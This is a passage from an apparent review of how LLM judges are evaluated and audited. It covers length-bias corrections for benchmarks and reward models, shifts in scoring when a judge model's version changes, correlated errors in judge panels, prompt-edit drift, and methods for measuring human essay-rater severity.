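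### Correcting scores without knowing the model

The AlpacaEval regression needs many models that have all answered the same instructions. Huang and colleagues presented a method at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025 that needs only a list of scores and answer lengths. They designed it for reward models and assume that each score is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length:

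*r*(*x*) = *r**(*x*) + *b*(|*x*|).

To estimate the bias at a given length, the method fits a line to the scores of the answers closest to that length, giving the nearest ones the most weight. The estimate is the line's value at that length. The method repeats the fit several times, giving less weight to outliers. The corrected difference between two answers is the difference in their scores minus the difference in their fitted values.

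For example, suppose a reward model gives a long answer 3.1 and a short one 2.6. Answers of the long one's length typically get 2.4, and answers of the short one's length typically get 1.6. The long answer is 0.7 above the usual score for its length and the short one is 1.0 above, so the correction ranks the short answer higher. The correction is right only if long and short answers are equally good on average, which is the method's central assumption.

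Huang and colleagues tested the method on 33 reward models from the August 2024 leaderboard of RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. The method raised accuracy by 2.93 points on average, and by 3.11 when combined with a small fixed penalty per character. The penalty alone raised accuracy by about 2.2 points, most of the combined gain.

Part of the gain comes from RewardBench's composition. Always choosing the shorter answer scores 60% on it, so almost any adjustment towards shorter answers raises the score. The regression method's gain was largest, at 3.14 points, when the researchers subtracted 1.4 times the estimated bias. A benchmark whose better answers were usually longer would probably show a smaller gain or a loss.

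A separate test avoids this problem. Huang and colleagues used original and corrected rewards to choose training pairs for Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, then measured the trained models on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. Training lowered the average score in every case, but by less with corrected rewards. With the FsfairX reward model, Llama's average fell from 62.7 to 60.5 with the original rewards and to 61.9 with the corrected ones. The fixed penalty again did nearly as well, at 61.8. Llama's answers on AlpacaEval were also 22% shorter with the corrected rewards.

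### Adjustments in current use

Researchers still use AlpacaEval, mainly to compare training methods on small open models. Wizwand's *Chat on AlpacaEval Length Controlled (test)*, a page that tracks published results, lists scores from May 2026 for models built on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. AlpacaEval's standard baseline answers date from 2023, so the benchmark is a weak test of the leading models of 2026.

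Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, applies a similar regression to human votes. In August 2024, LMSYS, the group that then ran the site, published *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, in which Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added terms for answer length, markdown headers, bold text and lists to the model that turns votes into scores. The length term divides the difference in length by the combined length of the two answers, so 20 tokens (words or parts of words) against 40 counts as a much bigger gap than 500 against 520. Length had the largest effect of the four features. With all four in the regression, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

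This adjustment removes a human preference, because the votes come from people, whereas an adjustment to a judge's verdicts is supposed to bring them closer to what people prefer. The effect also varies with the task. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search leaderboard went back to the ordinary regression by default in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there. In May 2026 Arena added two more terms to several leaderboards, one for the answer's position and one for models from the same company as the earlier turns of the conversation, to correct biases in votes from a new kind of session. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes another human-vote leaderboard that controls for length, markdown and loading time.

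Benchmarks that score each answer separately need a different adjustment. OpenAI's code for HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points at the same rate below. Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026), in *MeditronFO*, applied this adjustment to six models they had tuned on medical data, with Gemma-4-31B as the judge. Tuning raised the score of the largest model, Apertus-70B, from 39.4% to 49.3% before the adjustment and from 35.7% to 40.3% after it, about half as much. For two other models, EuroLLM-22B and Gemma-3-27B, the adjustment turned a gain into a significant loss.

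*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) estimates its own rate instead. Two models answer the same cases under three prompts that ask for different amounts of detail, and the rate is the change in score per character. An answer of median length, which is 1,151 characters for standardised clinical scenarios, keeps its score. Because the cases are the same at every length, harder cases can't distort the rate. But asking for more detail also changes the content, so the rate includes any credit the answers earned for extra facts.

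### Estimates from 2026

Recent judges still tend to give longer answers better marks in natural data. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from practising physicians and then ranked all the answers. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.7 Flash, Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.8-27B. The researchers compared answers to the same question under the same judge, controlling for the model that wrote each answer and its position in the list. Answers twice as long ranked an average of 1.31 places higher out of eight (95% interval 1.20 to 1.43) and scored 0.59 more rubric points. In simulated consultations with patients, the difference in rank was 1.66 to 3.00 places, depending on the number of turns.

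This seems to conflict with the October 2026 experiment in which Lukassen and colleagues found that recent judges, including Qwen3.8-27B, penalised extra words. But they lengthened correct answers to questions with a definite solution, while a longer answer to a physician may cover another drug interaction or a further test. Completeness was also one of the five criteria in the medical rubric. Ansari and colleagues say they can't tell useful detail from verbosity, and physicians hadn't finished reviewing the answers. The 1.31 places are therefore an association with length, not an estimate of bias.

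*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that all six of its judges gave higher scores to longer answers to the same question, with median rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. Yet average scores were nearly equal for two writers whose answers differed greatly in length. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 0.868 with answers of about 520 characters, and GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 0.875 with answers of about 230. The paper concludes that the judges reward the criteria an answer covers, and that length is a sign of coverage only within a question. This is plausible, but the comparison between writers is observational. The averages could also be nearly equal if Sonnet's answers were slightly worse and the judges gave them a bonus for length.

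Length can also affect a judge's accuracy, apart from any bias towards long answers. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected documents averaging about 9,250 tokens, with expert judgments. They divided each of six datasets into four groups by length and measured the accuracy of Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6. Accuracy generally fell with length on scientific surveys, long chains of reasoning and one set of research reports. On another set of reports, it peaked in the second-shortest group. Some judges were more accurate on longer creative writing, and medical reviews showed no consistent pattern.

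In one of their cases, a length adjustment might reduce the judge's error but couldn't properly fix it. A user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The report ran to about 12,000 tokens but spent only a few sentences on orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. Subtracting points for length would lower the judge's score for this report, but it would also lower the score of an equally long report that answered the question.

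### When length carries content

The main objection to these adjustments is that they remove credit for real quality along with bias. If judges favor longer answers mostly because they contain more information, as Hu and colleagues argue, setting the length term to zero also removes the credit for that information.

Results for GPT-4 Preview on AlpacaEval suggest that this happens. Human raters in Hu and colleagues' study preferred its concise answers to its ordinary ones only 11% of the time, but the adjusted win rate for concise answers in Dubois and colleagues' test was 42%. The two studies used different prompts, but the judge's unadjusted rates for concise answers were fairly close (16% and 23%). The adjustment therefore seems to have moved the score for concise answers much further from the human one.

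Whether this is an error depends on what the score is for. The same model wrote all the answers, so a measure of its underlying ability should hardly change with the prompt, and 42% is closer to that ideal than 23%. But a company choosing between a concise and a detailed prompt for its chatbot wants to know which answers its customers will find more useful, and the adjusted score would hide most of the difference.

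Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the user wants to compare models as if their answers were equally long. They defend it by noting that the adjusted ranking agrees better with human votes. This is relevant evidence, but the gain nearly disappeared with the larger Arena ranking. A rank correlation also can't show whether the adjustment is the right size.

Huang and colleagues respond to the objection with a constant that controls how much of the estimated bias to subtract. Their example is a set of prompts that all ask for concise answers, where length and quality are related and full correction would be wrong. The constant is useful if a team already knows how much of the relationship between length and score is justified, but the regression can't estimate that. Li and colleagues similarly concede that their Arena regression doesn't account for step-by-step reasoning,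 which can make an answer both longer and better. They propose randomised trials to measure the effect of length directly.

The choice can decide whether a model appears to have improved. After the HealthBench adjustment, the tuned Gemma-3-27B scored worse than the original. But when Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3.8-27B and Muse-Glimmer-30B compared the two models' answers to other clinical cases, their majority verdict favoured the tuned model. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues checked two of the judges for length bias and found almost no positive correlation between their preferences and answer length. The results don't strictly contradict each other, because the cases and scoring methods differ, but they suggest that a fixed deduction per character can penalise a model whose longer answers are better.

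Statistical controls can't separate the effects of length and quality when the longer answer is nearly always the better one. *JudgmentBench* (2026) first collected human comparisons in which the longer answer was the one designed to be better in 99.3% of pairs. The researchers therefore produced new versions with the lengths reversed and asked the same annotators to judge again. Even then they couldn't isolate length bias, because rewriting an answer to a new length may change its quality.

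If people have rated the same answers, a regression can estimate verbosity bias more directly. It models the difference between the judge's score and the human score as a function of length, so any credit that both give for length cancels out. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) demonstrates this on simulated ratings of short written requests. Length correlated with the human scores at 0.38 and with the judge's at 0.56. The difference, judge minus human, rose by 0.23 scale points for each standard deviation of length. This recovered a bias built into the simulation that five earlier checks of reliability and agreement had missed. The method measures bias relative to the human raters, so if they give credit for padding, the same credit from the judge is not counted as bias.

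## Experiments that replace the judge and keep the answers fixed

When a provider releases a new version of a judge model, a team can have the old and new versions score the same answers. Any difference in the scores then comes from the judge or from chance, and repeat runs of each version show how much is due to chance. The comparison can't show which version agrees more closely with human ratings unless people have rated the answers too.

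The most detailed experiment of this kind is Zhang and Yang's October 2026 study. Their formula for a judge's score shows why calibration can repair a shift in the overall level of the scores (their origin), but not a change in the order of the answers or a loss of resolution between them.

### Origin, order and resolution

Zhang and Yang describe a judge's score for an answer *x* as

*s*(*x*) = *g*(**w** · **z**(*x*) + *b*).

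Here **z**(*x*) is the judge's assessment of the answer on separate criteria, such as soundness and novelty. The weights **w** determine how much each criterion counts, and the offset *b* shifts every answer's total by the same amount. The increasing function *g* turns the total into a score on the scale. A new version of the judge can change **w**, *b* or *g*, and each change has a different effect.

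Suppose the old judge gives soundness and novelty equal weight. The table shows how it and three possible successors score four invented proposals.

| Proposal | Soundness | Novelty | Old judge | Origin moved | Order changed | Resolution lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7.5 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3.5 | 6 |

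The first successor has an offset one point lower. Its weights are the same as before, so there is a fixed route from any old score to the new one: undo the old *g*, subtract the old offset, add the new offset and apply the new *g*. With ₒ for old and ₙ for new, this is

*h*(*s*) = *g*ₙ(*g*ₒ⁻¹(*s*) − *b*ₒ + *b*ₙ).

This function is increasing, so the order of the proposals survives, and a team can estimate it from a set of anchors.

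The second successor gives novelty three quarters of the weight, which reverses the order of proposals 2 and 3. A fifth proposal with a soundness of 5 and a novelty of 7 would have received a 6 from the old judge, just like proposal 2. The second successor gives the fifth proposal 6.5 and proposal 2 only 5. No function of the old score can map 6 to both values, so the team has to score the proposals again.

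In the third successor, *g* has become almost flat, so every total rounds to 6. The judge's assessments of the proposals may still differ, but the scores are identical, so no mapping of the scores can recover the differences.

### Three open-weight version changes

Zhang and Yang replaced Qwen 3.5-27B with Qwen 3.6-27B, Gemma 3-27B with Gemma 4-31B, and Mistral Small 3.1 with Mistral Small 3.2. The weights of these models are public, so the researchers could use fixed copies and rule out unannounced updates. They also preregistered the prompts, measures and analysis code for each stage before any judge produced scores for that stage.

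The judges scored 348 research proposals based on machine-learning conference submissions from 2022 to 2026. Human reviewers had rated their soundness and identified flaws. Forty-eight of the proposals served as anchors: 12 sound, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary.

The table gives the shift in average score, in standard deviations. It also shows how many proposals in the old judge's top 30% dropped out under the new version, and how many dropped out in a rerun of the old one.

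| | Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | Gemma 3 → 4 | Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift on the anchors | 0.31 more lenient | 0.30 stricter | 0.65 more lenient |
| Shift on other proposals | 0.33 more lenient | 0.11 stricter | 0.45 more lenient |
| Top 30% replaced by the new version | 37% | 39% | 59% |
| Top 30% replaced in a repeat run of the old version | 24% | 24% | 38% |
| Top 30% replaced in a repeat run of the new version | 29% | 11% | 3% |
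| Kendall's tau between versions | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Kendall's tau between repeat runs (old, new) | 0.70, 0.68 | 0.70, 0.82 | 0.34, 0.76 |

The new version of Qwen mainly shifts the zero point of its scoring scale. It is more lenient than the old version by about the same amount on both sets of proposals, and most of the turnover in its top 30% would have happened without the version change.

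Outside the anchors, Gemma's average hardly moved because two opposite shifts nearly cancelled out. The new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the third of proposals that human reviewers rated lowest, 0.20 more lenient on the middle third, and 0.43 more lenient on the top third. Zhang and Yang treat this reversal as the clearest evidence that the proposals' order changed. The reversal alone isn't conclusive, because a judge that merely used more of the scale could produce it without changing the order. The stronger evidence is that tau between the versions is well below tau between repeat runs.

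Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so its average is not very informative. Zhang and Yang ruled out a parsing error, and the model's written justifications differed from proposal to proposal. When they asked it only to list defects, it found more in the flawed anchors than in the sound ones, so the fault was in how it turned its assessments into scores. Rewording the rubric without changing its meaning raised the standard deviation of the anchor scores from 0.31 to 0.53, still well below the old version's 0.94. The same model, with a similar prompt, spread its scores normally on 48 pieces of computer code, so testing it on code review would not have revealed the problem.

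The repeat runs don't show exactly how much of the turnover is due to the version change. Zhang and Yang report that turnover exceeds the repeat-run level by 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. These figures imply a total turnover of about 52% for Gemma and 34% for Mistral, but Zhang and Yang report 39% and 59% elsewhere. The two calculations may use different subsets or break ties differently. Tie-breaking matters for Mistral because 86% of pairs are tied under the new version. The excess is positive for all three models either way, but its size is reliable only for Qwen.

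### Shared facts and a single mapping

The new version might score a proposal differently because its training data included more about the topic, or even the paper itself. If so, giving both versions the same information should bring their scores closer. To test this, Zhang and Yang added a packet of facts about each proposal to the prompts for Qwen and Gemma. As a placebo, they used similarly formatted packets with facts about the general field but none about the proposal.

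The real facts closed the gap by only 0.06 standard deviations, which could be chance. The placebo packets moved it at least as much, by 0.11 to 0.17. Adding text to the prompt evidently mattered more than the content of that text.

This is stronger evidence against a difference in basic background knowledge than against a difference in expertise, because the fact packets covered only about 5% of the flaws reviewers had found. A second kind of packet, which listed defects, covered about 29%. It seemed to help at first, but a repeat test with Mistral didn't reproduce the effect, though that test was too small to rule out a moderate one. Packets written by experts might do better.

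The packets also showed a change that no severity adjustment would capture. When the researchers gave the judges a sound proposal with a list of another proposal's defects attached, Qwen 3.5 lowered its score by 0.95 points and Qwen 3.6 by only 0.30.

Zhang and Yang then tried to convert old scores into new ones with a straight line, *s*ₙ = γ*s*ₒ + δ. Fitted on 24 anchors, the line failed for both Qwen and Gemma. Gemma 3 had scored all its anchors between 6 and 8, so the line had to be extrapolated to lower scores. Lines fitted on 80 randomly chosen proposals usually corrected Qwen's average but failed for Gemma in 77% of attempts.

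Even a line fitted on the whole pool left nearly all the variation between individual proposals. The standard deviation of the gap between versions fell by less than 8%, from 1.14 to 1.06 points for Qwen and from 1.33 to 1.29 for Gemma. When the researchers scored everything a second time, Qwen's gaps for individual proposals correlated with the first set at only 0.25, so roughly three quarters of that variation is noise that no mapping could have removed. Gemma's gaps correlated at 0.81, so the new version had shifted the scores of particular proposals consistently. The line could not capture those shifts because it maps all proposals with the same old score to the same new score.

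The versions also seem to detect different things in the proposals. DeepSeek V4 Flash compared the old and new justifications for proposals whose score had moved by at least a point. It found the two justifications to be the same in substance in 46% of the Qwen cases, but in only 19% of the Gemma cases and 16% of the Mistral ones. In the formula, **z** has changed as well as **w**, so a mapping from old scores to new ones is even less likely to work.

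### An audit before the switch

Zhang and Yang base an audit of about 200 judge calls on the three failures. A team would run it on its own anchors before trusting a new version of the judge, asking three questions in a fixed order and stopping at the first warning sign.

| Question | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Has the new judge lost resolution? | More than half the scores are identical, or it barely separates sound anchors from flawed ones | Withhold it |
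| Has the order changed? | Tau between versions is below tau between repeat runs of both versions | Rescore everything with the new judge, or keep the old one |
| Has only the origin moved? | The versions disagree on pass or fail for more than 10% of anchors | Calibrate on the anchors |

The order makes sense, because calibrating a judge that gives everything a 6 would waste effort and could hide the problem. Separation is the difference between the average scores of sound and flawed anchors, divided by the spread within each group, and a value below 0.30 triggers a warning. Mistral's separation fell from 0.73 to 0.24, which was so close to the threshold that only about half of the resampled anchor sets triggered the warning. The share of identical scores was a far more reliable sign.

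Zhang and Yang tested the audit on two judges that had played no part in its design, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, using dated versions from March and April 2026. The newer judge was 0.45 standard deviations stricter on the anchors but still separated sound from flawed proposals well. The two judges disagreed on pass or fail for 12.5% of the anchors, so Zhang and Yang concluded that the team should calibrate.

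When 220 more proposals were scored, the shift grew to 0.73 standard deviations and the disagreement to 33%. Calibration on the anchors reduced the disagreement to 19%. This was useful for a team with a pass mark, but it didn't change which proposals a team would select if it took the top 30%, because an increasing function can't alter a ranking.

However, the GPT pair should have failed the second question. On the 220 proposals, tau was 0.66 between the two versions and 0.82 between two runs of GPT-5.5. On the anchors, tau was also lower between versions than between repeat runs of either version. Zhang and Yang based their diagnosis on the first and third questions alone. The three open-weight pairs also fail the second question, including Qwen, whose change Zhang and Yang classify as one of origin. If applied as written, the audit would never have recommended calibration for any pair with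 a repeat-run baseline. It needs a margin for how much extra reordering a team will accept.

The audit also doesn't show which judge is better. Gemma 4's scores had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the reviewers' soundness ratings, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five open-weight judges. A team that kept using the old Gemma to keep its rankings stable would have had a judge that agreed less with the reviewers.

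Zhang and Yang acknowledge that they formalised the thresholds after seeing some of the data, and that three version changes are too few to show how often each failure occurs. Estimates from their anchors were too high for Gemma's shift and too low for GPT's, so a verdict close to a threshold needs a larger check. They also found different shifts on code review than on proposals, so a team would have to repeat the audit for each kind of task.

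Another limit they mention is that a dated model version on a provider's API may change, unlike a fixed file. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, ran the same test with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o in May and June 2026. A measure of the evaluator's influence on an agent's preferences averaged 1.18 in May and was exactly zero in all eight June runs. Liu attributes this to a silent update, though a fault elsewhere in the pipeline could also produce a run of exact zeros. An audit done at a planned switch can't catch a silent update, which is why Li proposes continuous anchor monitoring.

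### Commercial judges in late 2026

A November 2026 experiment found large version shifts in some of the newest commercial models. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had twenty models review submissions to the ICLR 2027 conference before the organisers announced their decisions. Reviewers rate a paper from 1 to 4, and a 3 or 4 favours acceptance.

On 183 randomly chosen papers, Claude Opus 4.6 favoured accepting 62% and Claude Opus 5.5 only 10%. On 60 papers, Gemini 3.8 Flash favoured accepting 68% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen 15%. In neither comparison did a paper change from reject to accept. Repeat runs on 22 to 24 papers changed the decision on only one to five, in both directions for the Gemini models, so chance can't explain the drops. About 24% of human reviewers' initial ratings were a 3 or 4, so Opus 4.6 was much more lenient than the reviewers, and Opus 5.5 is stricter than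 they were.

The change wasn't a steady trend. On the smaller set, the share favoured by successive Opus versions was 82%, 46%, 54%, 17% and 12%, while OpenAI's models stayed between 0% and 29% throughout. Zhang and Yang's newer Qwen was more lenient and their newer GPT stricter, so a version number doesn't predict the direction. (On student essays, Sunkavalli's audit also found a shift in severity in all five of its version comparisons.)

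Telling the judge what share of papers to accept didn't help. With a prompt that gave the acceptance rate as about 30% and asked for ratings to match, Opus 4.6 favoured 92% of the papers and Opus 5.5 favoured 12%. A judge that sees one paper at a time cannot count how many it has already favoured.

The two Opus versions still put the papers in mostly the same order. Guo also asked each model where the paper ranked among all submissions, and the two versions' answers had a rank correlation of 0.73 on 57 papers. Repeat runs of the same version, on the smaller set, correlated at 0.94 and 0.87. If each version selects its own top 30%, the two Opus versions agree on about 46 of 56 papers, compared with 32 when they use their raw ratings. However, the new cut-offs didn't clearly improve agreement with human ratings, and the comparison with the conference's decisions can't be made until 16 December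 2026.

Guo then investigated whether the new Opus finds more fault with the papers or gives lower ratings for the same faults. After removing every score and recommendation from the written reviews, Guo had each version rate the critiques of both. On 79 papers, the total drop was 51 points:

- Replacing the old version's critique with the new one's lowered the share by 35 points.
- Another 30 points came from Opus 4.6 rating papers much more generously in its own reviews than its critiques alone seemed to justify.
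- Opus 5.5 rated the same critiques more leniently, which offset 14 points.

For the Gemini pair, the change of critique accounted for 51 of 71 points. Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, and Opus 4.6 listed 12. GPT-6.1 Sol checked the lists for 30 of the papers and found support in the text for 83% of the weaknesses from Opus 5.5 and 87% of those from Opus 4.6. The newer version mostly found more real faults, which fits Zhang and Yang's finding that Gemma and Mistral cited different defects after the version change.

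#### Lost correct judgments

Human labels can show whether a new version of a judge is better, and sometimes it is worse. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama grade passages from 0 to 3 for relevance to a search query. They kept the prompts fixed and compared the grades with those of human assessors.

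With a single direct prompt, GPT-4o Mini matched the human grade on 56% of pairs in one dataset and 60% in another, while GPT-5 Mini matched it on 36% and 39%. Across both datasets, 28% of all grades went from right to wrong when GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini. The paper describes this as 28% of the older judge's correct grades, but the figure is compatible with the fall in accuracy only as a share of all pairs. The fall in accuracy then implies that about 7% of grades went from wrong to right.

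With a second prompt, which had the judge check each passage against a list of questions, GPT-5 Mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-4o Mini. Whether the upgrade helped or hurt depended on the prompt, so a team can't rely on a general report that a new model is a better judge.

Small updates caused fewer new errors. From Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, only 2.3% of grades went from right to wrong under the direct prompt. Llama 3.1-8B was much more accurate than Llama 3-8B, but 6.7% of pairs still went from right to wrong. A team that compares only the two models' overall accuracy will miss these errors, which matter if they fall on a type of answer the team cares about.

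### Larger judges and repeated votes

A team that distrusts its judge might switch to a larger one or take the majority of several verdicts. Yang and colleagues tested both remedies in July 2026 with four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7B to 32B, and four releases of MiniMax, from M2 to M2.7. They used four datasets: LLMBar's adversarial pairs, PandaLM's broader comparisons, a sample of Chatbot Arena votes, and 200 graded answers to technical questions.

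The only upgrade that gave a reliable gain was from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-4B, which raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46% to 62% and also helped on the Arena sample. On PandaLM and the technical questions, even the 32B model did no better than the smallest one. Successive MiniMax releases never differed by more than 2.2 percentage points on the pairwise datasets. No judge was best on every dataset. GLM-5.1 did best on LLMBar and the technical questions, MiniMax-M2.7 on PandaLM, and mimo-v2-pro on the Arena sample.

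Using a stronger judge reduced bias more clearly than it improved accuracy. Yang and colleagues added a fixed, harmless padding string to LLMBar answers and measured how sensitive the verdicts were to it. Sensitivity was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax judges. This is consistent with length bias declining in stronger judges, although crude padding is an easy test to pass. Reversing the order of the answers still changed 14.7% of MiniMax-M2.7's verdicts.

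#### Correlated errors

Majority voting helps when voters make different mistakes. If a judge is right 60% of the time, the majority of five independent verdicts is right 68% of the time. If all five verdicts are copies of the first, the majority is right only 60% of the time.

Repeated verdicts from one model tend to share the same errors. Yang and colleagues measured the correlation between errors on LLMBar at 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax judges. Qwen3-1.7B scored 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. If its votes had been independent, adding more would have lowered its accuracy, because when each vote is wrong more than half the time, the majority is wrong even more often. The median error in predicting the accuracy of such juries was 8 or 9 points for formulas based on independent votes and less than 1 point for formulas that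 included the correlation.

Mixing models from different companies helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine judges decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The panel consisted of GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. With *k* judges and an average correlation φ between their errors, the number of independent votes they are worth is

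*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ).

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind couldn't raise this above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member, Qwen3-32B, 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Without human labels, however, a team can't know which member is best, so a panel can still be a reasonable choice. Kohli also used sentences that a hundred people had labelled, often with much disagreement, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings that lost the human vote.

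*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested the related habit of confirming a result with a judge from another provider. Five judges compared answers from nine chatbots in 4,000 Chatbot Arena battles, and the researchers ranked the chatbots by each judge's verdicts. Kendall's tau with the human ranking was 0.89 for both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 0.67 for both Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and 0.17 for GPT-6 Luna. The researchers had preregistered a prediction that the median would exceed 0.8, but it was 0.67. Haiku's ranking was closer to the human one than those of the two more expensive Claude models, which may apply different criteria from the casual visitors who voted.

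Requiring two of the three cheap judges to agree raised the share of correct conclusions from 80% to 90%. The whole gain came from filtering out GPT-6 Luna's mistakes, which left most comparisons involving Luna without a conclusion. Haiku and Flash-Lite each got 22 of 23 comparisons right and were wrong about the same one, so checking one against the other added nothing. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, and it is unclear from the study whether this explains its poor result.

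Collecting more verdicts didn't correct the judges that disagreed with people. With up to 100 verdicts per pair of chatbots, Opus 5.5 failed to settle on the human choice for 8 of 23 pairs, and Luna failed for 16. Extra verdicts reduce random error, but on those pairs the judges consistently preferred the other chatbot or were close to indifferent.

### Changing only the judge's prompt

A team can itself cause version shift by editing the judge's prompt. In the most extreme example, from the ICLR 2026 workshop paper *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, Zhu had ChatGPT score the same eight Gemini outputs under three versions of a judge prompt. The average score was 0.0 out of 10 with the first version, 8.0 with the second and 10.0 with the third.

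The judge marked all eight outputs as violating a required three-part structure under the first prompt and accepted all eight under the later prompts. The request that produced the outputs only implied this structure, so the prompt versions may have differed in whether they enforced it. If so, the edit changed the standard, and none of the scores was necessarily wrong. Eight outputs and one judge are weak evidence of how common such jumps are, but they support Zhu's advice to record the prompt version with every score and never to average scores across versions.

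In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested a milder edit that keeps the meaning the same. They gave 25 judges from six providers 880 items, each with two differently worded instructions. One instruction asked "Is this statement factually correct?" and its partner asked whether the statement was accurate. Like Lukassen and colleagues in their length test, they subtracted each judge's disagreement with itself on identical prompts.

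Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks. The loss was largest when the judge rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, about three times the loss on the next most sensitive task. It was still the largest when the researchers reduced the five levels to two, so the number of levels doesn't fully explain it. Teams are also more likely to plot pointwise ratings over time than any other kind of judgment, so casual edits to the prompt are especially risky for these ratings.

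Subtracting the noise can make an inconsistent judge appear insensitive to wording. If its verdicts on the same prompt often differ, rewording the prompt can't lower agreement much further. One judge looked more stable inside an agent program than through a direct API call for this reason. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret the result when a judge's self-agreement is below 90%. This check would be just as useful before comparing two versions of a model.

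## Auditing judges as raters of student essays

A language-model judge can score consistently and still mark every answer too low. Exam boards have long had the same problem with human raters. A large test may have hundreds or even thousands of raters, and a student's result shouldn't depend on which one marks the essay. Researchers in educational measurement have developed ways to measure how raters differ, and in 2026 several studies applied these methods to language-model judges.

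### What goes wrong with human raters

*Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* describes how testing programmes train their raters on a rubric and sample answers, certify them and monitor their marks. The raters still differ in severity. They can also show halo, where an overall impression of an essay affects the separate marks for grammar, argument and structure. And they can be inconsistent, sometimes because of the order in which they read. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* distinguishes assimilation, where a weak essay lowers the mark of the good one after it, from contrast, where it raises that mark. A language-model judge that receives each essay in a separate call can't show either effect.

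Human raters drift too. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, estimated the severity of a group of essay raters in five successive periods and found that it moved towards the average. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, says that some raters stay stable and others change gradually. A human rater's severity in one session is therefore a reasonable guide to the next, whereas a hosted judge can change completely from one day to the next.

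When a testing programme reuses a question, it can have the new raters mark some of the old papers again, a design that Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022) examined in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*. The re-marked papers serve as an anchor set for human raters. Across a whole programme, the drift can be tiny. Measurement Incorporated, in *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, reports a cumulative effect of less than one point on tests with score ranges of 432 to 582 points. That figure comes from the scoring company's own website, but it is plausible because one rater's growing severity can offset another's growing leniency in a large pool, which cannot happen when a single judge marks every essay.

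### Separating severity from quality

High agreement between two raters doesn't show that either is accurate. In the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), Thomas Eckes analyses the marks of 18 trained raters who placed 307 essays by learners of German on a four-level scale. Raters 13 and 16 were one of the best-matched pairs. They gave the same level to 60% of their shared essays, and their scores had a correlation of 0.84, but they were also the two harshest raters in the group. Raters 13 and 03 agreed on only 24% of their shared essays, but much of their disagreement was a difference in severity, since Rater 03 never gave the lower mark and their scores had a correlation of 0.66.

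A rater's average mark doesn't settle the matter, because a low average could also mean that the rater happened to get weak essays. The many-facet Rasch model separates the two by estimating everything that affects a mark at once:

ln(*p*ₖ / *p*ₖ₋₁) = θ − β − α − τₖ.

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that the essay gets level *k* instead of the level just below. On the right, θ is the writer's proficiency, β the difficulty of the criterion, α the rater's severity and τₖ the difficulty of the step up to level *k*. If θ is 1 and both difficulties are 0, a rater choosing between the two levels gives the higher one 73% of the time with a severity of 0 and 27% of the time with a severity of 2.

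The model works without any rater marking every essay, as long as shared essays link all the raters. To ensure this, Eckes had one rater mark two essays from each of the other 17 raters' piles. The model can then calculate a fair score, the score a rater of average severity would have given. One candidate's marks averaged 4.33, which rounds to level 4, but the fair score was 4.84, which rounds to level 5.

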